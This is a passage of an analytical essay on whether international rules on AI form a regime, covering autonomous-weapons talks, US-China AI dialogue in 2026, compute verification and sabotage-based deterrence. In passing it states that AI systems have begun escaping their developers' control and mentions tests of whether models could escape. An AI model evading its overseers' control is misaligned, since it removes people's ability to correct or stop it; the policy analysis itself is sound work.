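Verifiability fits the results best, since inspectors can check a good part of what matters in only the two working regimes. Equality of duties fits badly, because the biological ban has equal duties but weak institutions, while the NPT has unequal duties and a large inspectorate. Low military value probably made the chemical and biological bans easier to accept, but it cannot explain why so many states joined the NPT. Having only a few capable actors isn't enough to produce a working regime, as the case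 of tactical weapons shows.

Even the match with verifiability might be a coincidence. If five cases were rated high or low on a feature by coin toss, the chance that the ratings would perfectly separate the two working regimes from the other three cases, in one direction or the other, is 2 in 32. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 28% (1 − (15/16)⁵). A scholar who already knows which regimes work may also unintentionally rate their weapons as easier to inspect.

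How easily weapons can be verified also depends partly on states' own choices. Chemical stockpiles became easy to check once governments agreed to declare them, and tactical nuclear weapons are hard to count partly because Washington and Moscow never agreed to exchange figures. Good verification may therefore result from states' willingness to cooperate as well as encourage it.

The cases are also not independent of one another. The Geneva Protocol covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the biological convention committed its members to keep negotiating a chemical ban, which they completed two decades later. Egypt's refusal to join that ban is partly a response to Israel's nuclear weapons. Because the five cases share so much history, they provide fewer than five separate tests of the theory.

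## Observation: do existing international rules on AI form a regime?

Scholars judged the nuclear, chemical and biological bans after states had made them, but in December 2026 governments were still arguing over whether to have common rules on artificial intelligence (AI) at all. Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall into their "dead zone", where military and civilian uses look alike and inspections would reveal too many other secrets.

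Krasner's definition applies to a single area of international relations, and AI may span several. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) describes a debate over whether AI is one policy area or a collection of technologies with different risks. It notes that energy and environment ministries manage despite equally vague boundaries. But states have negotiated about AI in separate forums with different results, so it makes sense to look separately at military uses, highly capable general-purpose models, and the regulation of civilian products.

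### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. States have discussed such weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. A group of government experts then had until the end of 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement.

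The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to consider what *Regulating 'Killer Robots'* (Travers, 2026) described as a possible basis for a future agreement. Halfway through the meeting, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 members nevertheless failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The headline of JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

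In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar resolution.

On autonomous weapons, governments share the principle that a human must answer for the use of force, but they have not agreed on a norm. The Red Cross called for "meaningful human control" during the conference (ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026)). The Pentagon's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which gives commanders more discretion. China has supported a ban, but it has defined the banned weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not cover a weapon that a human could switch off. States have written no specific rules, and because the treaty's members decide by consensus, a single government can block any proposal.

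The 98 states could negotiate somewhere else. Campaigners against landmines and sympathetic governments did this in the 1990s, when talks under the same convention produced only weak limits. The governments completed a full ban in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. A ban on autonomous weapons negotiated this way could become a regime for its members, but the main military powers would probably stay out. For now, autonomous weapons fit Dimitrov and colleagues' description of a nonregime in which talks have stalled, although the general law of war still applies.

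### Declarations on military AI

Governments have found it easier to sign political declarations, which have no legal force. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, and the United States and China endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action" (GZERO Media, *China's nuclear noncommitment*). They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign (Fortune, 2024). At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States joined the declaration (Geopolitechs, *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*).

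A refusal to sign is ambiguous evidence because, as Kratochwil and Ruggie argued about violations, its meaning depends on how the government explains it. In A Coruña the head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, set out his country's own concept of "human-centered" military AI, which is hard to read as a rejection of the principle. But a regime requires governments to have fairly specific expectations of one another, and by 2026 the two countries with the most advanced AI had both stopped signing on to the text that came closest to stating them.

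In 2023 the United States also launched its own declaration, which more than 50 states have endorsed. They pledge to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of military AI and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These pledges are more like rules than anything the experts in Geneva agreed on. However, no one checks whether states keep them, and China and Russia have not joined.

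### Human control of nuclear launch

The most promising military case is the decision to launch nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of that decision. In November 2024, the White House said that Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima, had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Reuters, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser). An official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point. Because both rivals published the same commitment, it is better evidence of converging expectations than a declaration that one of them declined to sign.

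The commitment may still fail Jervis's test. No leader wants to hand a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so the United States and China may have promised only what each would do anyway. Keeping the promise would require a sacrifice if automation offered a military advantage, for example by allowing retaliation before incoming missiles destroyed the command system. The promise also doesn't specify how much human control is enough. A president who has a few minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation is formally in control, but might just follow it.

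Each side would also struggle to check the other's compliance. The software in a nuclear command system is among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and an inspector who learned how it worked might also learn how to disable it. This is the danger Coe and Vaynman described, but it is greater here than at an enrichment plant.

All five nuclear-weapon states attend the NPT's review conferences, but members failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons at the 2026 conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The omission is of limited importance because the treaty governs who may have nuclear weapons, not how their owners command them, and four other nuclear-armed states are outside it. The conference also adopted no final document, so any paragraph on AI would have gone unadopted. But it was the only occasion in 2026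 when Russia, which took part in neither the 2022 nor the 2024 statement, could have accepted the same wording as the other four nuclear-weapon states in front of nearly every other state.

There is therefore no regime for military AI as a whole. States share a principle, and some share the beginnings of a norm on nuclear launch, but they have no agreed rules and no procedure for judging a breach.

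### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI directly. Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line before it began. Late on the last night, the White House released a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

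China confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists as a single item. The U.S. and Chinese accounts match on substance but use different names for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's English text calls it AI throughout.

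Berkowitz also notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow had no list of qualifying incidents either, but it was still useful. The 1972 naval agreement was more developed, with banned manoeuvres and yearly meetings. In mid-November the AI channel was still under development, and the governments also planned to share practices for testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)).

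Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" on AI were necessary, but gave no details. China devoted one line of its official account to AI, calling on the two countries to strengthen communication, prevent security risks and keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*).

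Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's one line on AI did not mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work.

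### Have their expectations converged?

If they had, officials in Beijing and Washington would roughly agree on which American actions would break the agreement. Bessent's wording is too vague for that. Taken literally, a promise to involve humans in "any" military decision would rule out the guns on both countries' warships that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. A promise about "major" military actions would permit those guns, but might also permit an autonomous drone attack on a single ship, or a cyberattack that an AI system planned and carried out alone.

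An unwritten understanding can count, since Krasner accepts implicit regimes. But the less governments write down, the more the evidence has to come from their conduct or from how they explain themselves when accused of a breach. There was no known test of the understanding in the two weeks after the summit. China's published line supports only a general principle of human control, which the two governments had already stated more precisely for nuclear weapons in 2024.

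Their rivalry also continued. In the week of the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Krasner thought regimes irrelevant when each state mainly wants to widen the gap between itself and its rival, and the two countries are close to that situation.

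Bessent denied that the competition affected the military understanding, and Cold War history partly supports him. The American and Soviet navies kept to their agreement on incidents at sea while both countries built more missiles. Rivals in a race can still cooperate to avoid accidents that neither wants, so the incident channel has better prospects than any limit on how capable their models may become.

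The two countries' beliefs about the danger also seem to be becoming more alike. Thorbecke cites an analysis that found only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Leading Chinese companies have since done more. Tencent published 81 pages on its latest model, with outside evaluations of severe risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether one of its systems could escape human control. In September a Chinese government policy document added loss of control to its list of risks.

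For the knowledge school of regime theory, such changes are the most encouraging evidence in this area, because shared beliefs about causes can come before shared rules. But they do not show that China expects American restraint or offers its own in return. Thorbecke points out that the Chinese leadership has its own reason to fear autonomous machines, which might threaten the party's grip on power. Two governments that each control AI for domestic reasons will behave alike without having a regime, much as both sides in the Korean War left certain targets alone.

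### General models: summits and a scientific panel

Wider talks on the most capable models began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Hosts of later meetings broadened the subject to include economic growth and access to the technology. The table shows whether the United States and China joined each of the texts from these talks and the declarations on military AI.

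| Summit | Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Military AI | Joined | Joined |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models | Joined | Joined |
| Seoul, May 2024 | The most capable models | Joined | Did not join |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Military AI | Joined | Did not join |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI in general | Did not join | Joined |
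| A Coruña, February 2026 | Military AI | Did not join | Did not join |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI in general | Joined | Joined |

Both countries joined the New Delhi declaration, which was voluntary and dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI. Their agreement suggests that the text required very little of them, which is Downs and colleagues' point about shallow treaties. Companies made the most specific promises, at the Seoul summit of May 2024. Sixteen developers, including the Chinese firm Zhipu, agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would stop developing a model. Krasner's definition doesn't require the actors to be states, so such promises could become part of a regime. At present, each company sets its own level, and no government has agreed to hold other countries' companies to theirs.

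The United Nations has created the closest thing to permanent international institutions for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual global dialogue on AI governance. The dialogue's first two meetings are planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarises research once a year, but its mandate excludes military uses and it may not prescribe policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

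The panel will be a good test of the claim that knowledge produces regimes. If its reports lead governments to agree on how advanced models become dangerous, they should find it easier to agree on rules, as they did with quarantine once scientists understood cholera. The American vote is a poor start, because the panel's findings will be of limited use if the country with many of the leading developers distrusts its members.

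Governments therefore have a principle for general models, that the most capable systems may be very dangerous, and several places to discuss them. The norm that someone should test the models before release is widespread but vague, and states have not agreed on common limits. These arrangements fall short of a regime, but they are more than an absence of rules, because governments continue to discuss the subject and hold some of the talks in permanent institutions.

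### Civilian rules and the dispute over a regime complex

States have agreed on much more about ordinary civilian uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives welfare payments. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, lists 166 initiatives by international organisations between 2015 and 2021, and 154 by national authorities. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) cite this inventory in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* and argue that these arrangements already form a regime complex.

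Some states added AI to existing rules, as when they amended the 1968 convention on road traffic to deal with automated vehicles. Others wrote new texts, and the table shows the main ones.

| Arrangement | Participants | Legal force | Who judges compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Mostly rich democracies; the G20, including China, adopted similar ones | None | Nobody, though governments compare their policies |
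| UNESCO recommendation on ethics (2021) | 193 states, without the United States at the time | None | Nobody, though states report on progress |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Open to members and other states | Binding on states that ratify it | A conference of its members |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 27 EU states | Binding, also on foreign firms that sell in the EU | The European Commission, national authorities and courts |

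Whether this amounts to a regime complex depends on the definition. Tallberg and colleagues require only diverse, partly overlapping "governance arrangements" with no clear centre or ranking, and all four qualify. Cihon and colleagues, who quote Krasner's definition of a regime, set a higher standard by requiring at least three regimes on a common issue, with overlapping membership and potentially troublesome interactions. The OECD and UNESCO texts have principles and norms but few specific rules, and nobody can rule that a state has broken them. Only the European arrangements clearly have all four parts of Krasner's definition, but the AI Act is closer to the domestic law of a union than to a bargain among independent states.

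Harmful interactions between sets of AI rules are also hard to find so far. Cihon and colleagues give an environmental example: under the treaty protecting the ozone layer, governments promoted a group of chemicals that strongly warm the climate. Two sets of rules can conflict like this only if both require something. Most AI principles are too general to conflict, and a government can endorse them all without changing a law.

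A sceptic could object more broadly that the phrase misleadingly suggests order. The states most worried about one another's AI belong to rival security blocs, and they share no regime on the uses that could do the most damage. The gaps consistently concern military uses, since the EU AI Act exempts military systems, the Council of Europe convention exempts national defence, and the UN panel may not study either. On this view, the number of initiatives measures only official activity, and adding many more would not bring the United States and China closer to limits that bind them both.

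The objection is right about military uses and largely right about general models, but it is too strong for civilian uses. The United States and China both accepted the G20 principles in 2019, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted one American and one Chinese resolution on civilian AI by consensus. Rivals can also share technical standards for the same reason they share radio frequencies. Much of civilian regulation deals with what Stein calls coordination problems, whereas limits on military systems and the most capable models involve collaboration problems, in which a state may gain by cheating.

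Civilian AI is therefore best described as a loose regime complex, with binding rules at its European core and many voluntary principles around it. Cihon and colleagues expected in 2020 that this fragmentation would last, and it has. They left open whether the separate institutions would come to coordinate their work or prove inadequate, and advised governments to monitor which was happening.

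## Reasoning by analogy: what nuclear experience implies for governing AI

Because states have few common rules on AI, people who want more often look to nuclear rules as a model. In September 2026, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). People who want to win an AI race also draw on nuclear history. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in 2024 an official commission urged the US Congress to back a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI.

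An analogy is weaker evidence than a crisis or a statistical comparison. It can suggest what to expect if AI resembles nuclear technology in the ways that matter, but it cannot show that the resemblance exists. Regime theory helps identify which resemblances matter, such as whether rivals want restraint and can check one another.

### Hatz's review of 43 works

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews scholarship that draws lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. The review includes works that focus on AI's risks or governance, engage seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and make explicit recommendations. It excludes works that only propose extending existing law to particular uses, such as autonomous weapons. Hatz found 43 works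 that met these criteria and sorted them into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Nuclear history that scholars use | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | The years from the discovery of fission to the first attempts at control | Spies got into the Manhattan Project, so a leading developer cannot count on secrecy to give it time for safety work |
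| International security and strategy | Arms races and deterrence | Spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | The IAEA, the NPT and arms treaties | Chips may be easier to control than software |
| Domestic safety regulation | The licensing of nuclear power | Developers should have to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit |

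Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Scholars can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to describe a new rivalry. They can also learn what to avoid, and they conclude from the Baruch Plan, for example, that a rival will probably reject a proposal that locks in another country's lead. Nuclear history also makes radical ideas easier to discuss, since governments in the 1940s seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

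The finding depends partly on how Hatz chose the works. A writer who thinks the analogy is useless has little reason to study a nuclear case in detail and base recommendations on it, so the sample leans towards writers who find it helpful. Hatz also doesn't test whether the lessons are correct, and a policy can look promising to several scholars because they read the same history.

### Which part of a regime would each proposal supply?

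The best-known proposal is an "IAEA for AI". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives an unusually detailed version. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor whether companies and countries meet them, and help other countries to benefit from the technology. It would grow in stages, beginning with government institutes that test models and ending with inspections of data centres. In Krasner's terms, the agency would supply rules and decision-making procedures. States would first have to agree on the principle that some models are too dangerous to develop without oversight.

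Belfield's second proposal, a Secure Chips Agreement, would give states a reason to accept that oversight. Companies train advanced models on specialised chips, and only states whose regulation the agency had certified could import the best ones. This resembles the NPT's exchange of civilian nuclear technology for a promise not to build weapons. The agreement would establish a norm of reciprocity as well as trade rules. Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield reports that one to three companies control many steps in AI chip production, whereas 6 to 59 manufacturers make each item on the nuclear suppliers' dual-use list.

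The bargain looks less attractive to China, which makes AI chips of its own. Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project and leave agreements with adversaries to the last stage. Chinese officials could see the package much as Soviet officials saw the Baruch Plan. The proposal has also lost part of its basis, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the American executive order that Belfield cited as a first step towards domestic regulation.

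A ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would go further and supply a new norm. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft sets numerical limits, but its commentary describes these as best guesses and suggests that states might settle such details outside the treaty, as NPT members did with the IAEA over inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that would stop very large training runs through limits built into chips, a register of chips, and export controls. The plan consists mostly of rules and enforcement, and the paper doesn't assume governments already have the will to adopt it.

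Converging expectations have to come from governments, so none of these proposals can supply them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared a nonproliferation regime, a regime based on verification and an international monopoly on advanced AI, and concluded that it was too soon to say which was most feasible.

### What past agreements did about verification

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares what five arrangements were for, what powers they had, who governed them, and what happened when a state was accused of breaking them. The arrangements varied widely in their approach to verification.

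The American-Soviet START I treaty had some of the most intrusive verification arrangements. It allowed routine and short-notice inspections, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. At certain factories, inspectors from the other country were present day and night and could check any vehicle large enough to carry a banned item. New START dropped this permanent presence, a change that Wasil and colleagues tentatively attribute to its cost and to greater trust. The IAEA and the OPCW instead send international inspectors, but the IAEA can only report a violation and leave the punishment to others. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, relies on sharing information. The Biological Weapons Convention relies on voluntary reports and consultation, and it was defectors who exposed the Soviet programme.

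Wasil and colleagues conclude that any international AI agreement will probably need effective verification as a foundation. This seems right for demanding agreements between rivals, but their cases don't establish it for every agreement. Russia and the United States largely kept to New START's limits for several years after inspections stopped. Wasil and colleagues also studied only arrangements that states concluded, so their five cases cannot show how often a demand for inspections prevented an agreement.

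Wasil and colleagues also note that the IAEA and the OPCW help members with peaceful uses of the technologies they oversee, which gives poorer countries a reason to join. They recommend that an AI body employ strong technical experts because AI changes so quickly. Rules can fall behind the technology when every member must agree to update them. The Wassenaar Arrangement updates its control lists by consensus, and Russia has been accused of blocking the updates.

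### Jervis's four conditions in 2026

Jervis thought a security regime required the great powers to want a more regulated system, and therefore to be reasonably satisfied with the existing order. The United States and China meet this condition for AI at best partly. They want some regulation, since they have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but they are much less likely to agree on what order to preserve. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes an American policy of having as much of the world as possible use American models on American hardware, partly for the leverage this brings. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place.

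Each power must also believe that the others value mutual security. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to discuss losing control of AI but acknowledged a lack of trust between them. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that Beijing would intend to cheat. These outsiders' opinions don't establish what either president believes, and evidence from the Chinese side is especially thin. Still, nothing suggests the confidence in one another's restraint that Jervis found among the powers of the Concert of Europe.

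His third condition is that nobody sees expansion as the best route to security. The closest equivalent to expansion in AI is seeking safety through a decisive lead. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a report that compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A government that believes this has a strong reason to keep pursuing the lead, whatever its rival promises. The condition clearly fails for the United States and probably for China.

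Finally, all the powers must believe that war is harmful to them, and that pursuing security alone is too. Nuclear weapons already make a war between them extremely destructive. The case that an unrestrained AI race is too dangerous has become stronger because AI systems have begun to escape their developers' control. The Center for American Progress saw these incidents as a reason for urgent talks. But a government can find a race dangerous and still think that losing it would be worse. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, found little sign of an arms control agreement in June 2026 and described money and physical limits as the only real constraints.

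Judged by Jervis's conditions, the United States and China are unlikely to form a regime soon that limits their own most advanced AI. They are more likely to form one that mainly restrains others. The superpowers met the conditions little better in the 1960s, but they were still able to negotiate the NPT because they were cooperating chiefly to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China might similarly agree to keep certain AI capabilities from terrorists, or from each other's neighbours, long before they agreed to limit themselves.

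Two countries can also usefully restrain themselves in parallel without forming a regime in Jervis's sense. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that each country could work on AI safety for its own reasons, "regardless of what the other does". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes an earlier case in which each side had already decided to limit AI's role, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

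### What would inspectors count, and what would they learn?

Most proposals for governing AI start with chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, sets out the tasks of tracking where advanced chips are, verifying that they aren't being used for large-scale training, and certifying tests of models. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a narrower agreement, in which the United States and China would declare any training run above a set amount of computation and allow it to be monitored. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes the much more intrusive step of placing American and Chinese inspectors inside AI companies, where they could read messages, work logs and code.

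The table sets out what each kind of check could reveal, drawing on these proposals and on Daley's analysis.

| What inspectors check | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Whether a large secret run is possible | How much computing power a state could mobilise, and where to attack it |
| Power use, network traffic and chip activity | Whether a large run is under way | The timing of a company's experiments, and which sites do military or intelligence work |
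| The training run itself | Whether it stays within the limit | The methods that a company guards most closely |
| Tests of the finished model | Whether it has dangerous abilities | How useful the model would be in a cyberattack |
| Staff, messages and code | Whether anyone is hiding a project | Almost everything the company knows |

The first check is fairly close to nuclear accounting. A large training cluster needs a great deal of electricity, cooling and equipment, so it is easier to find than software. This makes advanced training a somewhat better candidate for inspection than Vaynman and Volpe's "dead zone" suggests. But the same cluster may serve ordinary customers one week and an intelligence agency the next, so inspectors could come closer to secrets unrelated to the agreement than they usually do at a nuclear power reactor.

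The temptation to cheat may also be larger with AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the detection rate an agreement needs rises with what the cheater could gain. In the earlier invented example, where one round of secret work has a 10% chance of succeeding, a rival must detect about 43% of attempts when success is worth 6 and about 88% when it is worth 10. Above about 11, even perfect detection of unfinished attempts is not enough, because the chance of succeeding at once makes cheating worthwhile. Daley similarly argues that if a lead in AI could become a lasting monopoly, the leader has little reason to accept monitoring, and "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

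Daley also argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Better analysis of electricity use or chip records detects more cheating, but it also lets an adversary deduce more secrets from the same data. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain. Domestic opponents of the agreement can then demand closer inspection, which worsens the original fear. Something similar happened in the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that most needed inspections.

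Engineers may be able to verify compliance without exposing secrets. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared training run will fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what it was computing. Such methods require both sides to trust the hardware. *If you can't trust, then verify* reports that in decades of arms control, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, because each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

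Negotiators can also exempt the most sensitive sites from full monitoring. Article VII of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would allow less invasive monitoring of military and intelligence data centres to make the treaty easier to accept. But a government's rival would then have good reason to worry about what was happening in those data centres.

Computing power is an imperfect measure of a model's abilities. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities from more computation during use, without a new training run. Uranium does not become easier to turn into a bomb nearly as quickly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel could keep revising the threshold, but each revision would give a state that disliked the agreement another chance to dispute it.

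Technical work on verification can begin before governments are ready to agree. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban. That would be far too long for AI. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, recommends preparing now, even if agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

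### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain AI development without any agreement. They adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still retaliate, into "mutual assured AI malfunction". Because data centres are vulnerable, a state that tried to get superintelligence first would have to expect its rivals to disable the project. According to Hatz's summary, this vulnerability could deter attempts at dominance.

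By Jervis's criterion, this arrangement is not a regime, because each state holds back only to avoid an immediate loss and would stop doing so as soon as it could protect or hide its data centres. It resembles the restraint of the two sides in the Korean War, who spared each other's sanctuaries. It might still work, since Jervis never claimed that restraint without a regime must fail.

A threat of sabotage is also harder to make stable than a threat of nuclear retaliation. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, but a government must disable an AI project before it succeeds, judging from incomplete evidence how close its rival is. It may strike too early, and the rival may not accept that a cyberattack on a commercial data centre was defensive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) worry about the related danger that other states might take extreme preventive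 action against the United States if they saw its AI as a severe threat. They suggest that the United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten those states.

To turn mutual sabotage into a regime, states would need a shared principle, for example that no country should build superintelligence alone, and a norm that a state which keeps to the limit is safe from attack. They would also need rules on which projects exceed the limit, and a procedure, such as a meeting or an inspection, that a suspicious government must try before it uses force.

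The clearest sign of a regime would be a state giving up a way of escaping the threat. The United States and the Soviet Union did this when they limited their missile defences in the ABM Treaty. An equivalent for AI would be a promise not to put the largest data centres underground or in secret locations. This promise would put a state at a disadvantage immediately and benefit it only if its rival also kept the promise, and the arrangement could be as fragile as the ABM Treaty.

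### Objections to the analogy

One common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. A nuclear weapon does one thing, whereas the same AI model may write software, design a drug and plan a cyberattack. Dodge and Hochberg therefore reject counting and capping AI as one would missiles. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" because a state that gave up the technology would lose enormous economic and scientific benefits. No NPT member gave up anything comparable when it renounced nuclear weapons. Belfield replies that rules can be limited to the most advanced models, which five to ten large companies develop. This answers the practical objection better than the economic one, because the most advanced models are also likely to be the most valuable.

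Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments controlled nuclear weapons from the start. Gibbons finds one useful parallel between the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But the harm comes from other people misusing the model, and nuclear history has no equivalent of releasing such a capability to the public. Shaw, Herzog and Potter warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states can regulate. They want governments, companies and security experts to shape the technology together.

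The chemical weapons ban is a partial answer. Its inspectors routinely visit private factories, because each government passes laws that bind its own companies. AI rules could work the same way if the leading countries had suitable laws. In the War on the Rocks podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Ferguson found that the US government had resisted regulation by individual states and left the matter to Congress, so the country with many of the leading companies lacked much of the domestic law that such rules would need.

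AI companies are also making their own rules. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how they are building safeguards against chemical and other weapons outside the existing treaties. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, has urged its rivals to pursue AI arms control. Uranium suppliers did not play this role in the 1960s. Company involvement could make rules easier to write, although a company may also favour rules that its competitors would find harder to meet.

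A more serious difficulty is that software is easy to copy. Anyone who obtains a trained model's files can copy them at almost no cost, whereas stealing a bomb gives a country only that bomb. Belfield replies that training a model still requires expensive, visible equipment, so inspectors can monitor training even if they can't control the finished model. This argument holds only until training ends. A regime based on chips would therefore have to act earlier than nuclear safeguards do, and also protect finished models from theft.

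Copying can also help cooperation, which the objection leaves out. The Lawfare article points out that the United States could share a new model with China at almost no cost. In Grieco's terms, this is an unusually inexpensive way to compensate a partner that worries about relative gains. But the United States would also give up the lead that many American officials see as their main protection.

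Finally, experts and governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Several works in Hatz's review contrast this with the agreement that followed Hiroshima. Belfield answers that tests of models will produce evidence to settle the question. The nuclear record suggests another reply. Agreement about the danger was not enough in 1946, when both superpowers knew what the bomb could do and still failed to control it.

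Disagreement does matter for whether restraint is rational. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published on the legal site Just Security, that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. This could be true if, for example, winning the race is dangerous for the winner. A participant in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* makes this point, saying that a superintelligence that escapes control would kill its owners along with everyone else.

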